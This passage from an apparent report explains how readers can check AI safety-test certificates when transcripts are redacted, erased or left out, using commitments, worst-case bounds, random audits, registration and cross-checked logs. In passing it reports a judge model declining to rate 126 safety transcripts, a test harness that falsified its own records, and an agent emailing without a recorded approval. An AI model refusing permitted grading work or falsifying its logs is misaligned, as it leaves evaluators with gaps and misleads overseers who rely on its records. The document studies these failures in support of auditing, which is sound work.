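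New random values work better when the copies have no visible text in common, as with a secret test item that the firm uses on two models. A plain digest of the item would be identical in both certificates, revealing the reuse to outsiders. The firm might prefer to hide this, but a hospital comparing two chatbots would benefit from knowing that both were tested on the same items. Shahid and colleagues include an optional version identifier derived from the content's digest, so that people can see whether two versions are identical.

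Cryptography cannot stop a reader from working out redacted details from the text that remains visible. If the next line of transcript 137 shows that the customer is the mayor of a particular town, removing the name does very little to hide who they are.

### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people can ask an organisation to delete their personal data, with exceptions that include data other laws require the organisation to keep. An audit log is useful because nobody can delete anything from it, so storing personal data in one conflicts with the right to deletion.

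Kodathala proposes destroying a record's content while preserving the fact that the record existed. In the invented case, the customer asks the firm to delete the name, and the firm destroys both the name and its random value. The name's digest stays in the signed list, but without the random value nobody can use it to test a guess. The hospital can still check the other fields.

Privacy law may not accept this as complete erasure. The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the board regards a digest of personal data as personal data, and considers digests made without a secret random value or key generally too weak for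 a public blockchain. It also notes that destroying a key makes the data unreadable only until somebody breaks the encryption. The board doesn't accept the difficulty of deleting data from a blockchain as an excuse, according to *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Public transparency logs raise the same issues because their entries are also permanent.

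Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, and Shahid and colleagues leave Article 17 to future work. The invented firm could lower its legal risk by publishing only the root of its Merkle tree and keeping the digests of individual fields on its own servers. It could also keep names out of the log from the start. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a log design still under construction, records sensitive values only as commitments, so that the operator doesn't have to retain personal data in bulk.

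Some commitments would keep the content hidden even after a future advance in code-breaking. In a Pedersen commitment, the firm turns the content into a number *v*, picks a secret random number *r*, and publishes *C* = *g*ᵛ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. For every possible *v* there is some *r* that gives the same *C*, so once the firm destroys *r*, no amount of computing can recover *v* from *C*. However, anyone who worked out which power of *g* equals *h* could open an old commitment to different content. A large quantum computer could find that power, so the commitment may not bind the firm permanently, even though it permanently protects the customer's privacy.

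Once content has been erased, by any method, nobody can recheck a claim that depends on it. Losing the customer's name hardly matters, because the verdict doesn't depend on it. But if the dangerous passage were erased and reviewers later found that the judge model had been too strict with similar replies, they couldn't tell whether the true count was 12 failures or 11.

The firm also can't prove that it destroyed every copy. A dishonest firm could use privacy as a pretext for destroying a transcript that would expose a grading error. If the log contains a dated entry for each erasure, as in Kodathala's design, a reader can at least see whether the firm erased the transcript before or after someone asked to see it.

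## Which conclusions still hold when some of the evidence is missing?

After a redaction, an erasure or a lost key, the hospital has only part of the record. It can still fully check the certificate's claims that don't depend on the missing part. It can narrow some other claims to a range, but it can't settle a few at all. To tell these claims apart, it needs an exact test of whether a record is enough to settle a claim.

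### When a record settles a claim

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define sufficiency by comparing possible runs of a test. The retained evidence is sufficient for a claim if any two runs that leave the same record also agree on whether the claim is true. In symbols, let τ be everything that happened in a run, φ(τ) the part that the evaluator kept, and *c*(τ) the correct answer to the claim. The evidence suffices for *c* when, for all possible runs τ₁ and τ₂:

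φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ *c*(τ₁) = *c*(τ₂)

A critic only has to find two possible runs with the same record and different answers to show that the record is insufficient. Suppose the invented firm keeps only its 500 pass-or-fail labels, 12 of which are "fail". The judge model might have graded every conversation correctly, or it might have passed five in which Model X gave dangerous instructions, which would make the true number of failures 17. The labels would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether Model X failed 12 times. They do show that the judge marked 12 conversations as failures.

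Better analysis of the labels wouldn't help, as *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) illustrates with a simulated hotel seller that may or may not have used a buyer's secret maximum price to set its own. If the sale leaves the same record either way, no statistic computed from that record can distinguish the two cases.

Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on which runs count as possible. If everyone agrees that the judge never makes mistakes, the run with 17 failures is ruled out and the labels become sufficient. Many arguments over sufficiency are about what could have gone wrong.

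A sufficient record can still be fabricated, just as a file with a matching digest can. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses "sufficient" more broadly, for a decision record that is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it.

### A trial on simulated hotel bookings

*ClaimReceipt* applies the definition to a simulated market in which one AI agent sells a hotel room and another buys it. Each buyer has private values for extras such as breakfast or a quiet room. The experiments measure the effects of two marketplace rules, or guardrails. One blocks questions about the buyer's budget, and the other stops the seller from forcing optional extras into the basic offer.

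Zhu and Chang wanted to check 12 claims. Six are economic claims about a single booking, such as whether the sale went through, what the buyer gained and what the seller earned. Two concern whether the guardrails operated. The last four concern the whole experiment: whether sellers responded to their incentives, whether the compared groups differed only in the guardrails, whether the results were stable, and whether the accounts were complete.

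They imported 1,392 records from six earlier experiments and worked out how many of the claims each type of record would determine:

| What the evaluator keeps | Claims determined | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scores | 0 of 12 | The inputs to the scores and the plan of the experiment |
| Transcript and outcomes | 0 of 12 | The buyer's private values, the rule for choosing an offer, the test set-up |
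| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 | The details that each particular claim depends on |
| Transaction receipt with its private part opened | 6 of 12 | Proof that the guardrails operated, and the plan of the experiment |
| Full ClaimReceipt record | 12 of 12 | Nothing, for these 12 claims |

The zeros reflect a strict standard. Zhu and Chang count a claim as determined only if a checker can recompute it. A transcript usually records whether the sale went through, but recomputing that result requires the buyer's private values. The 12 out of 12 is unsurprising, because Zhu and Chang wrote the list of claims and designed the record to cover it, and they call the record sufficient "by construction". The more useful result is that signing a record does not make it sufficient. The generic receipt had a valid signature but determined none of the claims.

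Their checking software gives each claim one of three verdicts. "Pass" means the evidence supports the claim, "invalid" means it shows a known fault, and "inconclusive" means it doesn't settle the claim. One of the imported experiments shows why the extra records are worth keeping. It had found that the guardrails raised the combined gain of buyer and seller by an average of 87.4 units with the smallest model. But the guarded and unguarded sellers had used different offer formats. When Zhu and Chang gave both groups the same format, the average increase fell to 7.2 units, with an interval that included zero. The software marked the original comparison invalid because the record included the two formats, a difference nobody could have noticed from the outcome scores alone.

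The software also recomputed the numbers, and every recomputed value matched. For 600 records with scripted sellers, it recomputed everything from the seller's policy to the final score. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offer, since a language model may not write the same text twice. Its verdicts also matched all five that the researchers had earlier reached by hand, although the researchers admit that a program with one fixed answer per criterion could have matched so few.

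### Removing evidence on purpose

In the study's new run of 30 transactions, 15 simulated buyers each shopped once with the guardrails and once without. Zhu and Chang signed the list of 30 before the first sale. Each sale produced a public receipt and an encrypted file with the openings for the private data. When all the evidence was available, the coverage check passed, and so did the protocol check, which tests whether the two groups differed only in the guardrails.

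When the final receipt of one transaction was then withheld, coverage and the claim that the accounts were complete both became inconclusive. The protocol check still passed, because the other 29 receipts and the signed plan were enough to show that both groups had used the same set-up.

In a second test, Zhu and Chang restored the receipt and withheld all the private openings. Coverage and the protocol check passed, since neither depends on the buyers' secrets. The six economic claims and the two guardrail claims all became inconclusive. These included the seller's profit. Profit is price minus cost, but without the buyer's private values nobody could confirm that the buyer would have accepted the offer. Zhu and Chang had predicted these eight results and fixed the prediction with a digest before the test.

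The extra record-keeping took 0.021% of the time spent running the model and about 9.9 kilobytes per transaction, so neither time nor storage is a good reason to leave it out.

The study has serious limits. All the evidence comes from one hotel simulation, and the new run used a single small model. One operator held every key, so the party that could have hidden a receipt also signed for the complete set. In a further test, the software caught all 11 faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes, but the researchers had designed the faults themselves.

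Their specification also proved hard to read. They asked a language model to predict the software's verdicts in 11 cases from the specification alone, but it ran out of space before answering. When they gave it one case at a time, it produced ten usable answers, and only three of the 11 cases matched the software's verdicts. It mainly confused faults that occurred before the evidence was committed with those that occurred after. They tested only one model, which may simply have misread the specification. But if a hospital and a regulator can read the same rules and reach different verdicts, the certificate does little to help them agree.

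### The worst case for 40 withheld transcripts

A verdict of "inconclusive" can discard information. If one of 30 receipts is missing, the missing receipt can change the share of completed sales by at most about 3.3 percentage points. A reader who needs only a rough figure could still use that share.

The same reasoning works for the invented certificate. The firm now withholds 40 of its 500 transcripts because it considers them dangerous. The hospital reads and grades the other 460 and finds 9 failures. The firm says that the remaining 3 of its 12 failures are among the 40, but the hospital doesn't have to take its word for that:

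- If none of the 40 failed, the rate is 9 ÷ 500 = 1.8%.
- If all 40 failed, the rate is (9 + 40) ÷ 500 = 49 ÷ 500 = 9.8%.

The true rate for these 500 conversations lies between 1.8% and 9.8%, whatever the firm says. The gap of 8 percentage points is exactly the share of transcripts withheld. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general rule. If *p* is the failure rate among the readable items and *m* is the share missing, then:

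*p*(1 − *m*) ≤ true rate ≤ *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*

Here *p* is 9/460 and *m* is 40/500, which gives the same two figures. Testing more conversations wouldn't narrow the range if the firm kept withholding 8% of them.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the claim:

| Claim about the 500 conversations | With 40 transcripts withheld |
|---|---|
| Model X failed in fewer than 10% | True |
| Model X failed in fewer than 5% | Inconclusive |
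| Model X failed in fewer than 1% | False |
| Model X failed exactly 12 times | Inconclusive |
| Model X failed less often than a rival with 60 failures in 500 readable conversations | True |

Incomplete evidence can also prove a certificate wrong. If the hospital had found 13 failures in the readable transcripts, the firm's count of 12 would be false, whatever the other 40 contained.

Researchers already report such ranges. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) asked AI models to recognise objects from their outlines in 500 images of fogged mirrors. One request to GPT-6 Luna failed for technical reasons, so they give its accuracy as 51.4% to 51.6%. They treated only that request as missing and counted answers in the wrong format as errors, because they had seen those answers.

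They also warn that these ranges are not confidence intervals. In the invented example, the range of 1.8% to 9.8% covers the failure rate only in the 500 conversations that took place. A hospital that wants to predict the failure rate in similar new conversations must also allow for chance, which widens the range to roughly 1% to 13%.

Some published conclusions still hold when the missing results are given their most extreme possible values. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a safety filter stopped the grading model from scoring about 1.1% of the inputs. Counting every unscored item first as harmful and then as harmless moved the main rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points and left the countries in the same order. Some results in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict people's answers,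 did not hold. At first, 117 of its 270 comparisons showed a clear difference, but 15 of those no longer did once the analysis allowed each missing answer to be anything from perfect to completely wrong.

The method needs a best and a worst possible value for each missing item. This is easy for a failure rate, because each conversation either passes or fails. Costs and profits have no such limits unless somebody can justify a cap, and without one, a single missing record leaves the average unbounded.

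### Why withheld items are rarely a random sample

Statisticians have long complained that worst-case ranges are too wide. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case approach to survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing items resemble the visible ones. For the invented certificate, that gives 9 ÷ 460, or about 2.0%.

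The assumption is hard to defend here, because the firm withheld the 40 transcripts for their content. A transcript in which Model X complied may contain a working recipe, while one in which it refused contains little that is dangerous. Withholding the dangerous transcripts therefore removes failures disproportionately. By the firm's own labels, 3 of the 40 withheld transcripts are failures (7.5%), compared with 9 of the 460 readable ones (2.0%). A dishonest firm would have another reason to hide failures.

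Evidence can also go missing selectively without anyone intending it. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues asked two models to rate 893 test transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly those about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 9. An evaluator using Opus 5 alone would have lost about 14% of the ratings, mostly on the subjects that matter most in a safety test.

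Such losses are also easy to overlook. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, the judge refused to score two of the six safety items for every model tested. The average was therefore based on four items, which the original report didn't mention. Publishing the judge's refusals for each item along with the score would fix this. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none of the same prompts, so the missing scores depend on the judge as well as the model under test.

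Between assuming nothing and assuming that the missing items are typical, there is plenty of middle ground:

| Assumption about the 40 withheld transcripts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 9.8% |
| At most half of them failed | 1.8% to 5.8% |
| They failed at most ten times as often as the readable ones | 1.8% to 3.2% |
| They failed as often as the readable ones | 2.0% |
| The firm's labels are correct | 2.4% |

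Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. A single figure such as 2.0% is more precise than the range in the first row only because it relies on an assumption that nobody has checked.

The assumption is sound when the firm uses a public random number to choose the 40, which it can do if it only wants to keep some test items secret for later use. The readable transcripts are then a fair sample of the whole set, and 2.0% is a reasonable estimate.

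### Rescoring some of the withheld transcripts

If the firm lets an auditor read a few of the withheld transcripts, the hospital can learn much more. Medical researchers use the same idea when patients' outcomes are missing. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) describes following up a subsample of these patients, for example by telephone, because patients with missing outcomes may differ from the rest.

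In the invented case, the auditor picks 10 of the 40 transcripts at random and grades them again. Suppose the judge misscored 5 of the 40. The chance that the auditor's sample contains none of the 5 is the number of ways to place all five errors among the 30 unread transcripts, divided by the number of ways to place them among all 40:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 17,100,720 ÷ 78,960,960 ≈ 0.217

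So the auditor would miss all five errors about 22% of the time. The chance falls quickly with a larger sample or more errors:

| Transcripts rescored | Chance of missing 1 error | Chance of missing all 5 | Chance of missing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 88% | 49% | 22% |
| 10 of 40 | 75% | 22% | 3.5% |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 2.4% | 0.02% |

A clean sample therefore makes it unlikely that the judge made many errors, but a few could remain. If the judge had misscored 10 or more of the 40, a clean sample of 10 would happen at most 3.5% of the time. The hospital can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the judge misscored no more than 9. If all 9 were failures that the judge had passed, the total would be 12 + 9 = 21 failures, or 4.2%. Checking 10 of the 40 has lowered the top of the range from 9.8% to 4.2%, so a hospital with a 5% limit can conclude, with the same confidence, that the failure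 rate is within it.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) regraded 59 accepted code changes under a new policy, and all of them still passed. That result doesn't rule out failures among other accepted changes, and the paper gives an upper limit of 4.95% for the true failure rate.

As with spot checks for missing files, the firm must not choose the sample. It also has to commit to its labels before the draw, or it could correct the sampled labels before the auditor checks them. The auditor should grade each transcript before seeing the firm's label, so that the label doesn't influence the grade.

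Auditors can improve on a purely random sample by reading the riskiest items first. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) did this to check an automatic scorer by hand. Reviewers read the 23 outputs that looked most suspicious out of 84 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then drew 20 at random from the other 61. Each of those 20 counted for about three outputs in the totals. In the invented case, the auditor might read the ten longest replies and then a random sample of the rest, since a long reply is less likely to be a refusal.

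Sometimes the firm will refuse to produce a transcript that the auditor has drawn. Election auditors have a rule for a similar problem. They draw ballots at random from a list, which may send them to the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) shows that the audit stays reliable if the auditors treat each drawn ballot they can't find as the one most damaging to the reported result. They don't need to assume the worst about missing ballots that nobody drew.

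Suppose the firm in the invented audit refuses to produce one of the ten transcripts, and the labels on the other nine are all right. Under the rule, the auditor counts the missing transcript as an error. The hospital can then rule out 15 or more errors but not 14, so there could be as many as 12 + 14 = 26 failures, or 5.2%. It can no longer conclude that Model X met the 5% limit.

### Choosing between a range, a sample and no verdict

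The hospital should calculate the worst-case range first, because it can do so without the firm's help. If the range lies entirely on one side of the hospital's limit, the withheld transcripts can't change the answer, and asking for them would needlessly expose dangerous material. With a limit of 10%, the hospital doesn't need to check the invented certificate's 40 withheld transcripts any further.

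A random sample is worth taking when the range includes the limit and an auditor can get access. The parties should agree beforehand on what to do if the sample contains errors. In the election audits that Bañuelos and Stark describe, auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The equivalent here is to regrade all 40 transcripts.

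Neither method can settle some claims, and the verdict on those should be "inconclusive". If the certificate says that Model X never gave instructions for making a nerve agent, a single unread transcript leaves the claim open, and a clean sample only makes the claim more likely. The problem is worse when the missing evidence affects every conversation. Without the rubric, the hospital can't regrade any of the 500 transcripts, so the worst-case range is 0% to 100%. If the firm won't say which version of Model X it tested, the hospital may have an exact failure rate for the wrong version.

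It helps to give a reason for that verdict. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to check discoveries by AI research agents, gives one of two, "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty". The hospital can fix an incomplete audit only by getting the missing evidence, while statistical uncertainty calls for more data, such as a larger sample or more test conversations.

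All these calculations depend on a trustworthy total. Bañuelos and Stark's rule works only if the auditors know the maximum possible number of ballots. If the invented firm had held 700 conversations but reported only 500, the range of 1.8% to 9.8% would not account for the other 200.

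## How can a reader tell that no runs or records were left out?

Suppose the invented testing firm held 700 conversations and picked 500 of them before it computed any digests. Its Merkle root covers those 500 transcripts, its signature is valid, and the firm can give the hospital an inclusion proof for any of them. The certificate passes every integrity check even though it leaves out 200 conversations.

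### How an intact log can be incomplete

A hash chain, in which each entry includes the digest of the one before, breaks if someone deletes an entry from the middle. But deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain in which every link is still correct. A reader also can't use the chain to detect a run that was never recorded.

Records go missing this way without any dishonesty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents and writes each decision to a hash chain. In five of the runs, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, and Shaw then crashed the database. The chains lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, at least one in each of the five runs, yet every chain still verified. Shaw could detect the losses only because the test clients had kept their own list of the answers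 they received.

Software can also fail to write an entry. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, or one with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made, though it contained nothing false and no sign of a gap.

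### Why a signed log can't prove a claim about every event

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that stronger signatures can't solve this problem. They start from three premises:

1. The audited party writes and signs its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take.
2. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record everything that passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
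3. The rule for checking a claim must be sound. It may return "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if the claim is false. In all other cases it returns "undecidable", which is the same as "inconclusive" here.

If every action in a history followed the policy, the claim is true. Adding one action that broke the policy makes the claim false, but the records stay identical if the audited party left that action out and no independent writer saw it. The rule therefore has to return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict has to be "inconclusive". This argument applies Zhu and Chang's test of sufficiency to a whole log.

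Signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that the audited party left out of the log, because that party computes them after leaving it out. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the log's latest digest that an outsider keeps, can't reveal the omission either, because it only exposes changes to entries that were already in the log.

The claim would be no easier to support without the first premise, which may seem too generous because a dishonest firm could also invent records. If the audited firm can deceive in more ways, more histories fit the same records.

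It is much easier to contradict a claim. If the records establish one genuine action that broke the policy, the claim is false in every history that fits those records, however many others are missing. In the invented case, one authentic transcript of a 501st conversation would disprove a claim that the firm held only 500. No number of transcripts from the firm's own files could prove that claim. (The narrower claim that 12 of these 500 conversations failed doesn't depend on what else the firm ran.)

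### One claim about emails, in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through a teaching example they invented. A firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm says that "a person approves every external email".

They first rewrite this as a checkable claim about every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The agent logs what it sends, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries, so each record has a different writer.

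| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email | March claim, from this state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and allow email to any address | No email to judge | Inconclusive |
| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server logged an approval four seconds before delivery | Met the policy | Inconclusive until someone matches every other delivery |
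| C | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log contains no grant | Broke the policy | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Inconclusive for the fourth | Inconclusive |

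In state C, somebody apparently clicked "confirm" in the chat window. But the agent's own interface recorded the click, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The verdict doesn't establish whether the user meant to send the email. It also depends on the server's log being complete, because the violation is a missing grant.

State D lacks that complete log because an hour of it was lost. No surviving record shows the grant, but it may have been logged in that hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss separately, as a record-keeping failure.

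State E is closest to the invented certificate. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor can't tell these apart from the valid signature on the other three entries, but could if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

Nobody ran an agent for this case, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested whether auditors who use their method reach the right verdicts. The proof doesn't depend on such a test, but one is needed to show whether the method is useful in practice.

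### Publishing the best of several campaigns

An evaluator can also leave out whole runs because it prefers the results of others. Suppose Model X's true failure rate is 4%, so that the invented firm should expect 20 failures in a campaign of 500 conversations. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer is:

Σₖ₌₀¹² C(500, *k*) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.0362, or 3.6%

If the firm runs 20 campaigns, each with fresh conversations, the chance that at least one of them shows 12 or fewer is:

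1 − (1 − 0.0362)²⁰ = 0.522, or 52.2%

| Campaigns run | Chance that the best one shows 12 failures or fewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 30.8% |
| 20 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 84.2% |

So a firm that runs 20 campaigns has a slightly better than even chance of getting a certificate for a failure rate of 2.4% or less, backed by 500 genuine transcripts. The confidence interval doesn't account for the other 19 campaigns, because it assumes there was only one. About one time in three, the best of the 20 would have 11 failures or fewer, and its 95% interval would end below the true rate of 4%.

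Similarly, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and then released the best, as Yang and Chen (2026) recount in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 private variants raised the best score by about 50 points on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

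Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden tries there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The number is higher when the variants are alike, because a company gains little by choosing among near-copies. In their illustrations, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. Often a lead is too small to be convincing even if there were no hidden tries. On one leaderboard, this was true of 391 of the 394 leads they checked between neighbouring models.

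The hospital can ask the same question about the invented certificate. If the true failure rate were 4%, a single campaign would produce 12 or fewer failures only 3.6% of the time, so a result of 12 is enough to conclude, by the usual 5% standard, that the rate is below 4%. With two campaigns, the chance that at least one would produce so few failures rises to 7.1%, so the conclusion would no longer meet that standard if one campaign had gone unreported.

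A true failure rate of 5% is much harder to hide. A single campaign would show 12 or fewer failures only 0.26% of the time, and it would take 20 campaigns for the chance of at least one such result to exceed 5%. A hospital that only needs the rate to be under 5% can therefore tolerate up to 18 unreported campaigns.

### Registering the runs in advance

If the firm publishes its plan before the first conversation, it can no longer decide afterwards which of the planned runs count. The plan needs a trusted timestamp or an entry in a transparency log, and enough detail to leave few choices open. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that fixes the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings, the limit on retries, the judge's prompt and version, and what happens to refused or garbled answers.

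Vaccaro shows how much these choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by publishing only some of the results.

Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer discourages people from trying again until they like the result. Vaccaro is replying to some economists who doubt that registration makes sense when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". The argument seems right for evaluations, since twenty campaigns of 500 conversations would be expensive with human testers, but a program can run them unattended.

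Registration doesn't stop a firm from running its 20 campaigns first and then registering only the set-up that worked. If the firm reuses the same 500 items, the registered campaign will probably repeat much of the earlier good luck. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. A firm can lie in its answer, but anyone who has seen the earlier runs could contradict it.

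*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test for models that have not yet been released. The researchers tested 14 models, then registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify. The first to qualify was Grok 4.20. Only its developer could have tried the test on it beforehand, so this method works best when the tester is independent of the developer.

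Registration should also cover what happens when a run breaks off, or the firm could abandon each campaign that starts badly and begin another. Under the protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it. The budget is the total chance of a wrong "pass" that the parties accept. Suppose the hospital accepts 5% and allows the invented firm up to five starts at 1% each. To show that the true failure rate is below 4%, a campaign could then have at most 10 failures, compared with 12 if only one start were allowed.

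A registry helps only if readers search it. If the firm registers 20 campaigns and reports one, anyone who searches for its name can find the other 19, but a hospital that reads only the certificate won't see them. The certificate could link to all the firm's registrations for the same model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes whether a publicly verifiable registration came before the test was developed. Still, a firm can choose not to disclose an entire outside assessment if nobody registered it.

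### Issuing a numbered ticket for each run

A plan sets the number of runs, and tickets help the reader account for each one. Before each conversation, the invented firm would have to get a numbered ticket from another party, which signs it and later publishes how many it issued. The firm would then have to return a result for every ticket, so a reader could see if ticket 137 had none. Zhu and Chang's software detected in this way that one of 30 receipts was missing, and it declared coverage inconclusive.

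The issuer has to publish the final number. Otherwise the firm could drop the last 50 tickets without leaving a gap in the numbering.

A missing result may have an innocent cause, such as a crash, so the firm should be able to return a ticket marked "failed to finish". A service can make accidental losses rarer by saving the record before it sends an answer, as Shaw's does. In 70 runs, most with a deliberate fault such as a crash or a full disk, Shaw's service handled 155,946 requests and never gave an answer without a record. It also left 287 records of decisions for which the client got no answer. A model service that worked this way would keep a trace of every conversation, including the broken ones.

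Numbering can reveal a missing run only if the run passed through the party that assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of AI agents, numbers the entries on each watched channel so that an omission leaves a gap, and states that its guarantee does not cover unwatched channels.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the numbering of records in simulated logs to estimate the true number of actions. When logs lost single records at random, the estimate's 95% range contained the true number 94% of the time. When 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the range contained the true number only 0.2% of the time.

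### Comparing two records in both directions

A second record, kept by a party the firm doesn't control, can reveal runs that have no ticket. If the invented firm reaches Model X through the developer's service, the developer's log of requests could serve. The hospital or an auditor would compare the two records in both directions:

- A conversation that appears only in the developer's log may be one that the firm left out. It may also be a debugging run or the work of somebody else on the same account, as in state E.
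- A conversation that appears only in the firm's log may be a fabrication, or the firm may have used a different copy of the model.

The auditor has to match individual conversations, since one omission and one fabrication would cancel out in the totals.

The best evidence for this method comes from Dai and colleagues. In 28 test runs, a harness falsified its own record, with 14 omissions and 14 fabrications. The harness's hash chain flagged none of them, while a log that the researchers kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

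The researchers knew what was false in those runs, so this was the easiest of their tests. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before the records existed and used a model from another company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. That fell to one after the researchers extended the exceptions they had named beforehand, so an auditor should expect to spend time learning a new log format before trusting the alarms.

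Careful reading was less reliable than checking against a second record. Of three AI models that read altered records on their own, one detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Panels of human readers detected 37% of the alterations. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

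The second record must cover the right events. A log of messages to and from the model can't show everything that happened on the computer where the agent worked, so the researchers also logged the programs that ran there. They recorded only whether each program reported success or failure, so they could still miss a change to its final output.

It also matters who holds the second record. The researchers ran both the harness and the outside log, and anyone who runs both could falsify them together. They therefore fetched the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. For the invented certificate, the provider is the developer of Model X, which would also like a low failure rate. If it agreed with the firm to hide 200 conversations, the two logs would still match. A cloud company that hosts the model would be a better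 source for the second record.

### Estimating what both records missed

A reader can sometimes compare two incomplete records to estimate how much is missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Theodoro applies this method, called capture-recapture, to logs of AI agents.

Suppose the firm's log lists 500 conversations, the developer's lists 600, and 480 appear in both. The firm's log then contains 480 ÷ 600 = 80% of the conversations in the developer's log. If entries are missing from each log independently, the firm's log should also contain about 80% of all conversations, which puts the total at about 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625. The two logs together list 620 different conversations, so about five are missing from both.

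Theodoro tested a version of this on agents whose logging software was repeatedly stopped and restarted. The 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 of the 300 planned runs for technical faults, and the rate falls to 90% if those count as misses.

The method needs records that fail for different reasons. Theodoro's two message logs tended to lose the same actions in the same outage, and using only those logs, the range was right in just 10 of the 277 runs. The method worked when Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the files and outgoing messages. In simulations, slightly uneven losses cut the success rate to 19% while the ranges stayed almost as narrow, so a reader would have had no warning.

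Theodoro's main test did not include an adversary. If a firm deliberately keeps 200 conversations out of both logs, the hospital can't detect the omission from the overlap between them, so it should use the estimate only for accidental losses.

### Runs that touched no recorded path

All these remedies work only if someone other than the firm records the run. If the invented firm rehearses its test on a private copy of Model X, it needs no ticket and sends nothing through the developer's service. The reader then has no second record to compare, and the registry shows only the campaign the firm chose to register.

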